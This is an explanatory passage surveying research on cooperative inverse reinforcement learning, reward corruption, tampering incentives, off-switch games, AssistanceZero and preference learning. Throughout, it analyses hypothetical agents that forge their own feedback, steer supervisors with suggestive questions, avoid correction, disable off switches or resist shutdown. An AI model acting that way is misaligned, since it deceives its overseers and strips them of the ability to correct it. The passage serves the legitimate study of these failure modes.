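The theorem allows every observation to be wrong, which is extreme, so Everitt and colleagues limit the errors to at most q of the "risky" states. They also assume that the agent can reach any state, stay there for any length of time, and find high rewards in many states. They then consider two kinds of Bayesian agent. The first maximises the reward it observes, while the second uses observed rewards only as evidence and maximises the expected true reward. They suggest that CIRL can be seen as a way to build the second kind.

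Both can still fail almost completely. For any number n of risky states and any q of at least 2, there are sets of possible environments in which the worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n. With ten risky states, the agent settles in a state worth 0.1 when another is worth 1. After visiting every state, the Bayesian agent prefers one of them based on the observed rewards. But in another possible environment with identical observations, errors in two states hide that the preferred state is the worst and one that looks poor is the best. More visits provide no new information, because the agent sees the same rewards every time.

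This result is about the worst case. If the prior is accurate, the agent that maximises expected true reward still does as well as possible on average. But treating data as evidence doesn't protect a robot from errors that don't show up in its data, including in CIRL.

### How many observations are enough?

Decoupled data allow the agent to compare observations of the same reward from different places. The positive theorem in the 2017 paper keeps the assumption that at most q states are corrupt, which now means that anything the agent observes *from* those states may be wrong. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent can then learn the true reward of every state if, for each state s′, at least one of these conditions holds:

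- it can observe the reward of s′ from a state that designers have made safe from corruption
- it can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states

The second condition works by majority vote. Among 2q + 1 observations, at most q are wrong, so at least q + 1 are right and agree with each other. If at most one state is corrupt, three observations are always enough. Suppose the reward of the pantry is either 0 or 1:

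| Observed rewards of the pantry | What the agent can conclude when q = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | nothing, since this observation may be the wrong one |
| 1 and 1 | the reward is 1, since otherwise both would be wrong |
| 1 and 0 | nothing, since either may be wrong |
| 1, 1 and 0 | the reward is 1 |

Two observations of a state's reward may be enough to determine it if they agree. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, there are two states, and from each of them the agent observes that the first state has reward 0 and the second has reward 1. These rewards must be correct, because any other assignment would mean that both states are corrupt, and q = 1 allows at most one corrupt state. An ordinary reinforcement learner would observe only the reward of the state it is in, 0 in the first and 1 in the second. It could exclude only the possibility that both readings are wrong, which leaves three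 possible reward functions.

Under the theorem's conditions, the average regret of the Bayesian agent that maximises true reward falls to zero over time. The agent learns the rewards in finite time, but the proof gives a very loose upper limit on that time because it has the agent wander at random. For a 5 by 5 grid with five actions, the limit is almost 8 × 10¹⁶ steps. An agent that plans its visits would need far fewer.

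CIRL often provides evidence about a state from fewer places than required. The robot observes only what the human does in the present state, so it gets direct evidence only about states within a few steps of her. In the building, perhaps only the junction and the entrance hall offer a choice that leads to the kitchen. If one of these two places could be corrupt, they would not be enough unless the designers could guarantee that the other was not.

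The count of more than 2q does not include evidence that comes through θ. If kitchens and pantries share a feature, such as containing food, a choice near the pantry is also evidence about the kitchen, so the robot has more places from which to check. But a misread action near the pantry also distorts the estimate for every place with food. Everitt and colleagues leave open what the conditions would be when an agent has infinitely many states and must generalise between them.

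### The robot that can switch off its cameras

In an example from Everitt and Hutter, a cleaning robot has switched off its cameras and sees no dirt. Its predictor can evaluate this situation only from what it learned in other situations. Everitt and Hutter don't specify which human actions would teach the predictor that switching off the cameras has low utility.

Some actions would provide direct evidence. If the resident takes a towel off the lens or turns the cameras back on after a power cut, she is choosing a future with working cameras over one without. The robot would have to see her do this, perhaps with a second camera.

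To illustrate the route through θ, suppose the robot considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under D, the resident values a clean floor at 2, and under V, she values a camera picture without dirt at 2. Where the cameras cover the floor, cleaning has the same value under both hypotheses, so the robot's belief would not change however often she vacuumed there.

Now suppose the robot has to choose between cleaning, which it knows will make noise and lower her reward by 1.2, and switching off the cameras. Cleaning is worth 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 under both hypotheses. Switching off the cameras is worth 0 under D and 2 under V, so its expected value is 1, and the robot switches them off.

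But suppose that, before making this choice, the robot hears the resident wipe under the sofa, where the cameras can't see. If wiping takes her no effort and β = 1, she would do so 88 per cent of the time under D and half the time under V. The robot's belief in D therefore rises to 0.64, which lowers the expected value of switching off the cameras to 0.72. The robot now cleans, because it has learned about a state with no cameras from an action that had nothing to do with switching them off.

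The example works only because the robot considered both a clean floor and a clean picture as possible goals, and her action distinguished between them. It also assumes that the robot scores an imagined future with its current predictor and represents the floor in that future as still dirty. Everitt and Hutter call this use of the current predictor *simulation optimisation* and say that decoupled data can't replace it. If the robot instead maximises the reward signal it will receive later, it may override the predictor, and the false reward will also override any penalty for doing so. Whether the robot should account for data it expects to receive later is a separate problem.

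### A misread action

According to a 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues, AI safety researchers disagreed about whether CIRL agents were vulnerable to corrupt data. Some argued that such an agent has no incentive to corrupt its observations, because it uses them only as evidence about the human's reward. Others replied that it still observes only a signal that depends on the reward, much as a reinforcement learner does. The paper gives an example in which a CIRL agent has no incentive to corrupt its observations and still ends up with the maximum regret.

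The example has two abstract states, which could stand for a radio being off or on. At each step, the robot can turn the radio off, turn it on or wait. Turning it off or on always succeeds. The resident's action affects what happens only if the robot waits while the radio is on, when she can press "off" or "keep playing". Whenever the robot waits in this state, it sees her press "keep playing", but the radio still goes off half the time.

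Two hypotheses explain this:

| | She wants quiet | She wants the radio |
|---|---|---|
| What she really presses | "off" | "keep playing" |
| What the robot sees | "keep playing", because its perception fails when the radio is on | "keep playing" |
| Why the radio goes off half the time | the "off" button works half the time | the radio cuts out half the time |

Each observation is equally likely under both hypotheses, so Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. If the robot starts with a 10 per cent belief that its perception fails, that belief will still be 10 per cent after it has watched her a thousand times. It therefore concludes that she probably wants the radio and keeps it on permanently, even if she wants quiet.

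When the radio is off, her actions have no effect on what happens next, so they reveal no preference and the robot can't use them to check its conclusion. All its evidence about the radio comes from the one state where its perception may be failing. The theorem requires either a safe state or, when q = 1, at least three states, and the example has neither.

The robot in this example allows for a failure of its own perception, which many designs wouldn't, but it still goes wrong. In the later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues point out that a model of a noisily rational human doesn't describe data that the agent has tampered with, since a corrupted action need not look rational. The robot can't learn a better model from its own experience because it never sees θ or the rewards, so the designer has to supply one. Everitt and colleagues also say that the agent's conclusions are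 highly sensitive to the choice of model and to the prior.

The 2017 paper notes that misleading a CIRL agent took a much more elaborate construction than misleading a reinforcement learner, and that CIRL agents may therefore be less vulnerable. A small change to the example would also keep the robot from being misled. If it saw the resident turn off a different radio in a room where its perception was reliable, and assumed that she feels the same about both radios, it would have evidence from outside the corrupt state.

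### Why stories and careful evaluations rank higher

Everitt and colleagues compare four sources of reward data by asking from how many states an agent can observe a given reward:

| Source | Rewards the agent can observe from its present state | Does it meet the theorem's conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward signal | only that of the present state | only if no state is corrupt, or every state is safe |
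| Human actions in CIRL | relative rewards of states reachable in a few steps | often not |
| Stories | that of any state a story can describe | yes, if the agent can get stories in enough places |
| Occasional careful human evaluation | that of any state the supervisor assesses | yes, if the agent receives the evaluation in a safe state |

Stories are better evidence than human actions because what they describe doesn't depend on where the agent is. A robot can come across stories about a burning kitchen while it is in the library, the hall or the workshop, and compare the versions. An agent might still find a place where it receives only stories about its own greatness, but stories from enough other places would outweigh them.

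Careful evaluation meets the condition about safe states because the supervisor can assess a situation after the agent has returned to the laboratory, where the designers have checked its sensors. One reliable assessment is then enough, no matter how many other states are corrupt. For example, the robot in the shower could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower.

The ranking applies to errors that depend on where the agent is when it receives the data, such as sensor faults, but not to errors that the human or storyteller makes everywhere. If a resident turns left out of habit in every corridor, a hundred observations of her would repeat the same mistake. Biased stories and a supervisor's fixed misconceptions cause the same problem. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such errors probably need different assumptions. They also consider stories and careful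 evaluations harder to build into a working agent than CIRL, and expect an agent that combines several sources to be the safest.

The theorem and the ranking are theoretical, but *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) tested a narrower form of decoupling with neural networks. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the user to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. Suppose the user rates working at 1 and pressing a certain button at 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to every rating. An ordinary agent that presses the button receives a rating of 10 and learns to press it again. With decoupling, the extra 10 is as likely to be added when the user is rating working as when the user is rating the button press, so on average working keeps its lead of 1.

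They tried this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples and could tamper with the blocks that stored its feedback:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Training on rewards that the agent couldn't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

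Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval. Approval takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent can consider one step at a time. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the level of an agent with nothing to gain from it. The approval came from a program that had learned from the true rewards, so the experiment didn't test human judgement.

Uesato and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the corruption adds the same amount to every answer in a given state. The radio example breaks this assumption, because the robot sees "keep playing" whatever the resident presses. When corruption replaces every answer with the same one, the answers contain no information, so asking about a different action doesn't help.

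## Planning on human actions that have not happened yet

A robot that plans an hour ahead can expect the resident to act many times during that hour, and each of her actions will change its belief about the reward parameter θ. It can score a plan using the belief it holds now or the belief it expects to hold later. Everitt and Hutter found that this choice affects whether the robot has a reason to interfere with what people tell it.

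### Three ways to score a plan

In their model, the agent simulates the courses of events that a policy might lead to, and the reward predictor scores each one. A simulation contains the agent's actions and observations, written h here, and can also contain the data that people would supply along the way. D stands for the data received so far and D′ for the data that the simulation adds. RP(h | data) is the reward that the predictor gives to h after training on those data. Everitt and Hutter define three scores:

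stationary score = RP(h | D)

dynamic score = RP(h | D, D′)

counterfactual score = Σ P(D̃ | default policy) × RP(h | D̃)

The *stationary* score uses only the data received so far, while the *dynamic* score adds the data the plan would produce. The *counterfactual* score trains the predictor on D̃, the data the agent would have received if it had followed a fixed default policy from the start. The agent can't be sure what those data would have been, so the sum runs over the possibilities, and the agent works out their probabilities from everything it has observed.

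Everitt and Hutter compare the stationary and dynamic scores for an agent that has inferred that people disapprove of stealing before its reward predictor, a separate module, has learned this. For example, a household robot that needs a ladder can buy one or take the neighbour's, either openly or at night so that nobody finds out. The predictor currently gives 3 to buying and 5 to taking, but it would give −20 to taking if the neighbour complained.

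| Plan | Stationary | Dynamic | Counterfactual, if the default is to ask people first | Counterfactual, if the default is to stay in the dock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a ladder | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Take the neighbour's openly | 5 | −20 | −20 | 5 |
| Take the neighbour's at night | 5 | 5 | −20 | 5 |

With the stationary score, the robot takes the ladder even though it can foresee the complaint, and it stops stealing only after the complaint reaches the predictor. The dynamic score counts the complaint in advance, so the robot won't take the ladder openly. Everitt and Hutter see this as an advantage, because the predictor benefits from what the agent already knows. But taking the ladder at night still has a dynamic score of 5, because it produces no complaint.

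The counterfactual score depends on the default policy. If the default is to tell people each morning what the robot might do and record their replies, the neighbour would have objected to theft, so both thefts score −20. If the default is to stay in the dock, nobody would have mentioned theft, so the robot steals.

The stationary score can also lead an agent to abandon its plans halfway, because new data change its reward function. Everitt and Hutter compare this to a person who keeps making dental appointments and cancelling them at the last moment. An agent that foresees these changes is more dangerous. Its future reward function will make it do things that its current one scores badly, so it has a reason to stop new data from reaching the predictor, perhaps by incapacitating the people who supply them. Everitt and Hutter therefore recommend the stationary score only for agents that plan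 as if their reward function will never change. Such an agent has no reason to ask questions, because no answer could raise the score of a plan.

The counterfactual score avoids these changes of mind and works with non-Bayesian predictors. However, it takes extra computation, and the agent can't ask for specific information and train the predictor on the answer. Instead, it depends on the data that the default policy would have produced, which may not be relevant.

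### A reason to distort the data

An agent that uses the dynamic score can raise a plan's score by arranging to receive favourable data. Everitt and Hutter imagine a city that puts an AI system in charge of its water, electricity, traffic and public funding, and lets residents train it through a website. The system discovers that it can submit feedback itself, and soon approves everything it does, including submitting that feedback.

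One mathematical example uses a very simple predictor that stores the rewards reported for particular histories and returns the latest entry. The true reward is always below 1/2, so a policy that leaves the data alone has a discounted total of at most 1/(2(1 − γ)). A policy that adds a false entry of 1 for the current history at every step has a total of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the total is 10 with tampering and at most 5 without it, so the agent tampers.

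A better predictor would be harder to mislead and might give low rewards for tampering at first. But Everitt and Hutter think that a long enough run of false data would mislead many practical predictors, and that the later gains could outweigh the early losses. Making the predictor learn more slowly would reduce this risk but also delay the effect of genuine corrections.

An agent can also mislead the predictor without forging anything. In another example from the same report, a robot that finds paperclips easier to make than pencils asks its supervisor a question worded so that she is very likely to answer "paperclips". Her answer is genuine but reveals little about what she wants.

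Suppose she is equally likely to want either product. The one she wants is worth 1 to her and the other 0, and the extra effort of making pencils subtracts 0.2. If the robot asks a neutral question, she names the product she wants 90 per cent of the time. If it asks the suggestive question, she says "paperclips" 95 per cent of the time, whichever product she wants. A naive predictor treats every answer as 90 per cent reliable, while a careful one accounts for the wording of the question.

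| | Neutral question | Suggestive question |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic score with the naive predictor | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Dynamic score with the careful predictor | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With the naive predictor, the suggestive question nearly always leads to 90 per cent confidence in paperclips, the cheaper product. The robot therefore prefers to ask it, although the supervisor then gets only 0.49 on average. The careful predictor learns nothing from the suggestive question, so the robot prefers the neutral one.

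### What a Bayesian robot can expect to learn

Everitt and Hutter's solution is an *integrated Bayesian* agent, which, like a CIRL robot, is its own reward predictor. Such a robot can't expect to shift its belief in a direction of its choosing. For any plan π,

Σ P(D′ | π) × P(θ | D′, π) = P(θ)

where the sum runs over all the data that the plan might produce. The left side is the robot's average future belief in θ, and the right side is its present belief. The two are equal because each term on the left is the joint probability of θ and D′, and adding these over all possible D′ gives the probability of θ.

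The neutral question is equally likely to raise the robot's belief in paperclips from 0.5 to 0.9 or to lower it to 0.1, so its average stays at 0.5. After the suggestive question, the belief is 0.5 whatever the supervisor says. But an agent that knows how the supervisor responds to the suggestive question can expect the naive predictor's belief in paperclips to rise to an average of 0.86.

Everitt and Hutter propose a test based on this difference for systems with a separate predictor. The agent may follow a policy only if it expects the predictor's belief in each possible reward function to stay the same on average. Under this test, the agent may ask the neutral question but not the suggestive one. But if the agent can predict exactly what the predictor will learn, there might be no policy that passes.

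A Bayesian robot still benefits from learning, even though its average belief doesn't change. The neutral question raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.8, because it can choose the product after hearing the answer. The integrated design also solves the ladder problem, because the robot's belief about the reward already includes its knowledge that people disapprove of stealing. It therefore scores both thefts at −20 without waiting for a complaint.

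Everitt and Hutter prove that the integrated agent is indifferent between two policies that produce different data but lead to the same actions and observations with the same probabilities. This result is fairly narrow, and they call the setup "somewhat contrived" because an agent with better data would normally use it to choose better actions. They expect the integrated agent to prefer policies that produce more informative data, which are often but not always the policies that leave the data uncorrupted.

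The robot's belief stays the same on average only according to its own model. If it mistakes the suggestive question for a neutral one, it sees neither advantage nor harm in asking it. An observer who knows the supervisor could then predict that the robot will become more confident in the paperclip hypothesis. The design also doesn't help when corrupt data fit the true and false hypotheses equally well, which is why Everitt and Hutter still want decoupled data. Exact Bayesian reasoning is often too slow.

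In the later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues classify these designs by what each agent has a reason to influence, and illustrate them with a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, she corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

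| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will observe | Sets both rewards to +1 and gathers rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current reward function and plans for later changes | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores later changes | Accepts the user's correction and gathers diamonds |
| Learns the intended reward function directly | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |
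| Uses the reward function that a safe default policy would have led to | Gathers diamonds, if the default policy visits the user |

The agents that use their current reward function correspond to the stationary score. The integrated Bayesian predictor, like CIRL, uses direct learning. Everitt and colleagues show that a direct learner's only reason to influence the user's data is to make that data more informative. This result assumes that the data doesn't affect the world, carries no information about how the world works, and isn't an input to the reward function.

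CIRL doesn't satisfy all of these assumptions. When the resident vacuums, she gives the robot evidence about θ and also cleans the floor, so the robot may have a reason to steer her towards vacuuming to get the floor cleaned. In the general game, the reward can also depend directly on her action.

Seeking more informative data can be dangerous. For example, Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about her preferences. A direct learner may also ignore a correction that it considers uninformative. Ignoring it is harmless if the correction is mistaken, but not if the robot has misjudged the person who gave it.

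### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how a robot can benefit from planning on a future human action. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the human. It can act immediately, which includes disabling its off switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

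Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot instead waits and leaves its off switch working, a human who knows U and chooses well will allow the action when U is +10 and stop it when U is −10. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is 4 more than acting immediately.

This gain comes from treating her future decision as evidence about U. If the robot expected her to switch it off 40 per cent of the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. The stationary score also gives 1.2 for waiting, because it doesn't use her permission as data and so still values the action at 2 in simulations where she has allowed it.

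Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

The first term is the gain over switching off, and the second is the gain over acting. In the example they are 6 and 4, so the advantage is 4. The advantage is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

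The paper models a human who makes mistakes with the same noisy choice model as CIRL. If she makes the wrong decision with probability p, waiting in the example is worth 6 − 10p, so it is better than acting only if p is below 0.4. With β = 0.1, she errs 27 per cent of the time and waiting is worth 3.3, so the robot waits. With β = 0.02, she errs 45 per cent of the time and waiting is worth 1.5, so the robot acts without her.

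Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −10, and the robot thinks it is probably good. Waiting for the human is better only if the human's error rate is lower than the probability that the action is bad. A robot that is 95 per cent sure the action is good should therefore wait only if the human's error rate is below 5 per cent. Acting without waiting is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

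*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a robot that estimates a human's utilities from the preferences she communicates. If she is only boundedly rational, the robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about her utilities. This uncertainty is not always enough, as the example with a 45 per cent error rate shows.

The advantage of waiting also depends on what the human knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), give an example in which an assistant does better not to defer to a perfectly rational person. She wants to delete some files and knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant doesn't know the version, but it knows whether the code it has written is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely:

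| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human can't tell whether she is approving legacy or modern code. Her best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average reward of 1. The pair can average 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code. Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal if the assistant has no useful information that the human lacks. When it does have such information, telling the human more can make the assistant defer less often. This is a problem for using CIRL as a safety measure, because a more capable system is more likely to know things its user doesn't.

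### When the robot's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the off-switch theorem assumes a robot with correct beliefs. In Carey's examples, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 if θ is 0 or −50 if θ is 1, with both values of θ equally likely. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and calculates +54 instead of −50.

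A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because it believes that action is better for both values of θ. In 5 per cent of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss in these games reduces the expected reward by 2.5. The other games can't make up for this, since no game gives a reward above 2. Letting the human order the robot to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey.

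If designers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can get an expected reward of 0.9 by recommending the safe action and ordering a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. But a faulty robot may then avoid situations in which she can give the order. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a robot without faults shuts down and does nothing useful. If the reward exactly replaces what the robot expects to lose by shutting down, the robot will still avoid the shutdown button whenever doing so brings even a slight benefit.

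These examples all use a faulty reward function, but Carey writes that a wrong prior would cause the same problems. In the off-switch example, suppose the robot is 99.9 per cent sure that its action is good, although the correct figure is 60 per cent, and it expects the human to err 1 per cent of the time. It values acting at 9.98 and waiting at 9.89, so it disables the switch. At the correct probability, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5.9. If the robot had waited and the human had switched it off, it would still have been 91 per cent sure that the action was good.

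*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether treating a shutdown as evidence is a strength or a flaw in a CIRL robot. The Alignment Forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* accepts that misspecification is a problem but points out that any method can fail if its designers implement it wrongly. This is a reasonable defence of CIRL as a way to learn what people want, but it is less convincing for an off switch because, as Carey notes, people need the switch when everything else has failed, including the robot's prior.

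*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes replacing an agent's single reward function with several in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task. Its central theorem is that no single reward function can satisfy all five standard conditions for accepting shutdown and correction in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its own reward.

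### Learning while acting

The ability to plan on future human actions is also a reason to prefer assistance games to *reward learning*, in which a system first learns a reward function from human data and then acts on it. Shah and others argued this in 2020. As Garber and colleagues summarise the argument, an assistance game combines learning and acting in a single policy, so behaviour such as active learning can emerge without anyone designing it separately.

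Suppose a resident will reach for either the tea or the coffee in three steps, and the robot considers both equally likely. Boiling water takes three steps, and making either drink takes one more. A robot that expects to see her choice boils the water now and has the right drink ready after four steps. If the right drink gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the discounted reward is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A robot that finishes learning before it acts waits for her choice and only then boils the water, so it takes seven steps and its discounted reward is about 0.48. A robot that acts on its current belief and never updates it makes the wrong drink half the time, so its average discounted reward is about 0.33.

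The best plan is easy to find with two drinks but very hard to find with many possible goals.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, attempted this in a simplified version of the block-building game Minecraft. The human can see a plan of a house and the assistant can't. The world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and there are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Both players receive a reward of 1 for correctly placing or removing a block and −1 for doing so incorrectly. Some tasks, such as digging a foundation, require little knowledge of the plan, while others, such as adding decorations, require a lot.

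Laidlaw and colleagues first trained assistants with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns directly from the rewards. In tests on unfamiliar houses with a simulated human, the basic version gave no help, and the best version built only 7 per cent of the house. They think the reward signal was too noisy, because it also depended on what the human did and because even a sensible guess about the house was sometimes wrong. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

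One of their adjustments was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks. This helped slightly, but they warn that it could be dangerous, because such an assistant might stop the human from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the house from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero knows the rules and can tell who has won, but an assistant knows neither the reward nor the human's next action. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to make four predictions from the history of the game:

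- which action the assistant should take
- how much reward will follow
- which type of block belongs at each place
- what the human will do next

The search uses these predictions to simulate the human's actions and estimate the rewards. Because the network takes the whole history as input, adding a simulated human action can change the predicted house, so the assistant can consider what it would learn from her when it plans. With the same simulated human, the assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced her building actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search after training, apparently because the network had already learned to act as well without it.

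### Predicting real people

An assistant trained with a simulated human will help real people only if they behave like the simulated one. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models with recordings of five people who built houses in 18 sessions. One model, which was trained with PPO and approximated Boltzmann choice, predicted people's actions poorly. Its cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, was 12.2, compared with 1.9 for the best model that imitated the recordings. It also built too fast, finishing 79 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent.

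The imitation models were too slow, because their small errors accumulated. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning. It had a cross-entropy of 2.0 and finished 26 per cent of a house in three minutes. These results are evidence against using Boltzmann choice to predict detailed behaviour, but they don't show how much it would distort a robot's inferences about the house.

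They then compared their assistant with two others. One was a *pretrained* assistant, which predicted the human's next actions and carried them out when it was confident, much like autocomplete software for programmers. The other started from the pretrained assistant and was trained by *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) to imitate a human expert helping others to build. The table shows results from tests with the simulated human and average helpfulness ratings, out of 5, from a study with real people.

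| Assistant | House completed | Human building actions | Share built by assistant | Rating by real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% | – |
| SFT | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | – | 4.0 |

In the human study, each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone and with each of three assistants. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and they were impressed by how it learned from corrections. Once, it had built the walls too high. When the human removed a block, it inferred the correct height and removed the other extra blocks.

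This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a complex goal from human actions and use it to help, but weaker evidence that assistance games are better than the methods companies use to train chatbots. Those methods usually include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of a system's outputs train a reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test RLHF because it is hard to apply to a game with a second player and they thought people would struggle to judge single actions, such as moving left or up. Participants could also see an exact goal, so the task avoided the problem of people not knowing what they want.

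Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train a language model with an assistance game. Messages would be the actions, and a written task description would replace θ. One language model would play a user with that task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, because the answers could improve its later messages. It would have less reason to deceive the user, because the judge would know the real task. These expected benefits depend on how closely the simulated user resembles real users and how well the judge can assess the result.

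### Learning to assist over many rounds

AssistanceZero learns to respond to a fixed model of the human, so it doesn't show how two independent players could develop a good joint policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a game with many short rounds. In each round, the human sees a new value of θ and acts, and the assistant responds. Unlike the robot in the original CIRL game, the assistant sees the reward afterwards, but this doesn't reveal what the human will want next, because θ can change from round to round.

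As in the cooking games, searching through every possible policy would take too long, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players. The human's algorithm uses her past preferences to calculate a good policy for each player. She then follows her own policy and changes it only rarely. The assistant never sees the policy calculated for it, but because her behaviour is stable, it can learn a good response from the rewards. The two can therefore develop a shared code without agreeing on one beforehand.

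The guarantee compares the players' total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight. Over T rounds, the players get at least 1 − 1/e of that total, or about 63 per cent, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). The shortfall per round therefore approaches zero. If the players start with a shared way of translating sequences of human actions into assistant policies, the shortfall grows only as about √T. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

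The paper's guarantees are theoretical, and they require that the human follow her part of the algorithm and that the whole sequence of preferences be fixed from outside the game before the first round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits on what the players can learn if preferences can change in response to earlier rounds. The guarantees therefore don't cover an assistant whose behaviour changes what its user wants.

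## Comparison with learning from preferences

In a CIRL game, the robot learns from whatever the human does. A designer can also show the human two pieces of behaviour and record which one she thinks is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the first evidence that these comparisons could train large neural networks with a reasonable amount of human feedback. Everitt and Hutter were referring to this method when they wrote that preferences give a reward predictor information only about past events.

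### How the method works

Christiano and colleagues wanted to teach tasks that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as controlling a simulated robot whose body is nothing like a human's. Their system runs three processes at once:

- An agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the predicted reward.
- The system takes pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person. She picks the better clip, calls them equal or says that she can't compare them.
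- A reward predictor, which is a neural network, adjusts its rewards to fit her answers.

The predictor's rewards imply a probability for each answer:

P(she prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the predictor gives to the two clips. Training raises the probability of the answers people gave. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It works like Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is far better.

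On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, an agent trained with 5,500 comparisons improved substantially on most of them. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same algorithm trained on the game's score, because people tended to reward any progress towards overtaking other cars. In Q\*bert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task without a ready-made reward function, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

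### The junction as a question

The Bradley–Terry formula is the choice model used for the junction, with two options, β = 1, and the total reward of a clip in place of the value of an action.

Suppose the robot shows the woman two recordings of earlier walks, one from the junction to the kitchen and one from the junction to the workshop. Under K she wants the kitchen and under W the workshop, with the same values as before. If she prefers the kitchen clip, the robot's belief in K rises from 0.5 to 0.88, as it did when she turned left. If the robot allows for a random answer one time in ten, the belief rises only to 0.84.

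The arithmetic is the same, but the situations differ in four ways:

| | A turn at the junction | A comparison of two clips |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the options | the building, and what occurs to her | the system |
| When the options happen | afterwards, if at all | before she chooses |
| What choosing costs her | the option she gives up | a few seconds |
| What the choice changes | where she goes and what the robot learns | only what the predictor learns |

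The system knows what options the person chose from because it set them. The shopper who overlooked the cheaper peanuts, for example, would have been shown both packets. But a person comparing clips may still misjudge what they show. Everitt and Hutter mention a real case in which an agent that was supposed to grab an object placed its hand so that it only looked to a non-expert as though it was holding it.

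Comparisons are quick to make. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per question. A person can also compare two accidents without having either. Making a comparison leaves the world unchanged, so a robot has no reason to steer the person's answer for its side effects, whereas a robot learning from a resident's actions might steer her towards vacuuming because that also cleans the floor.

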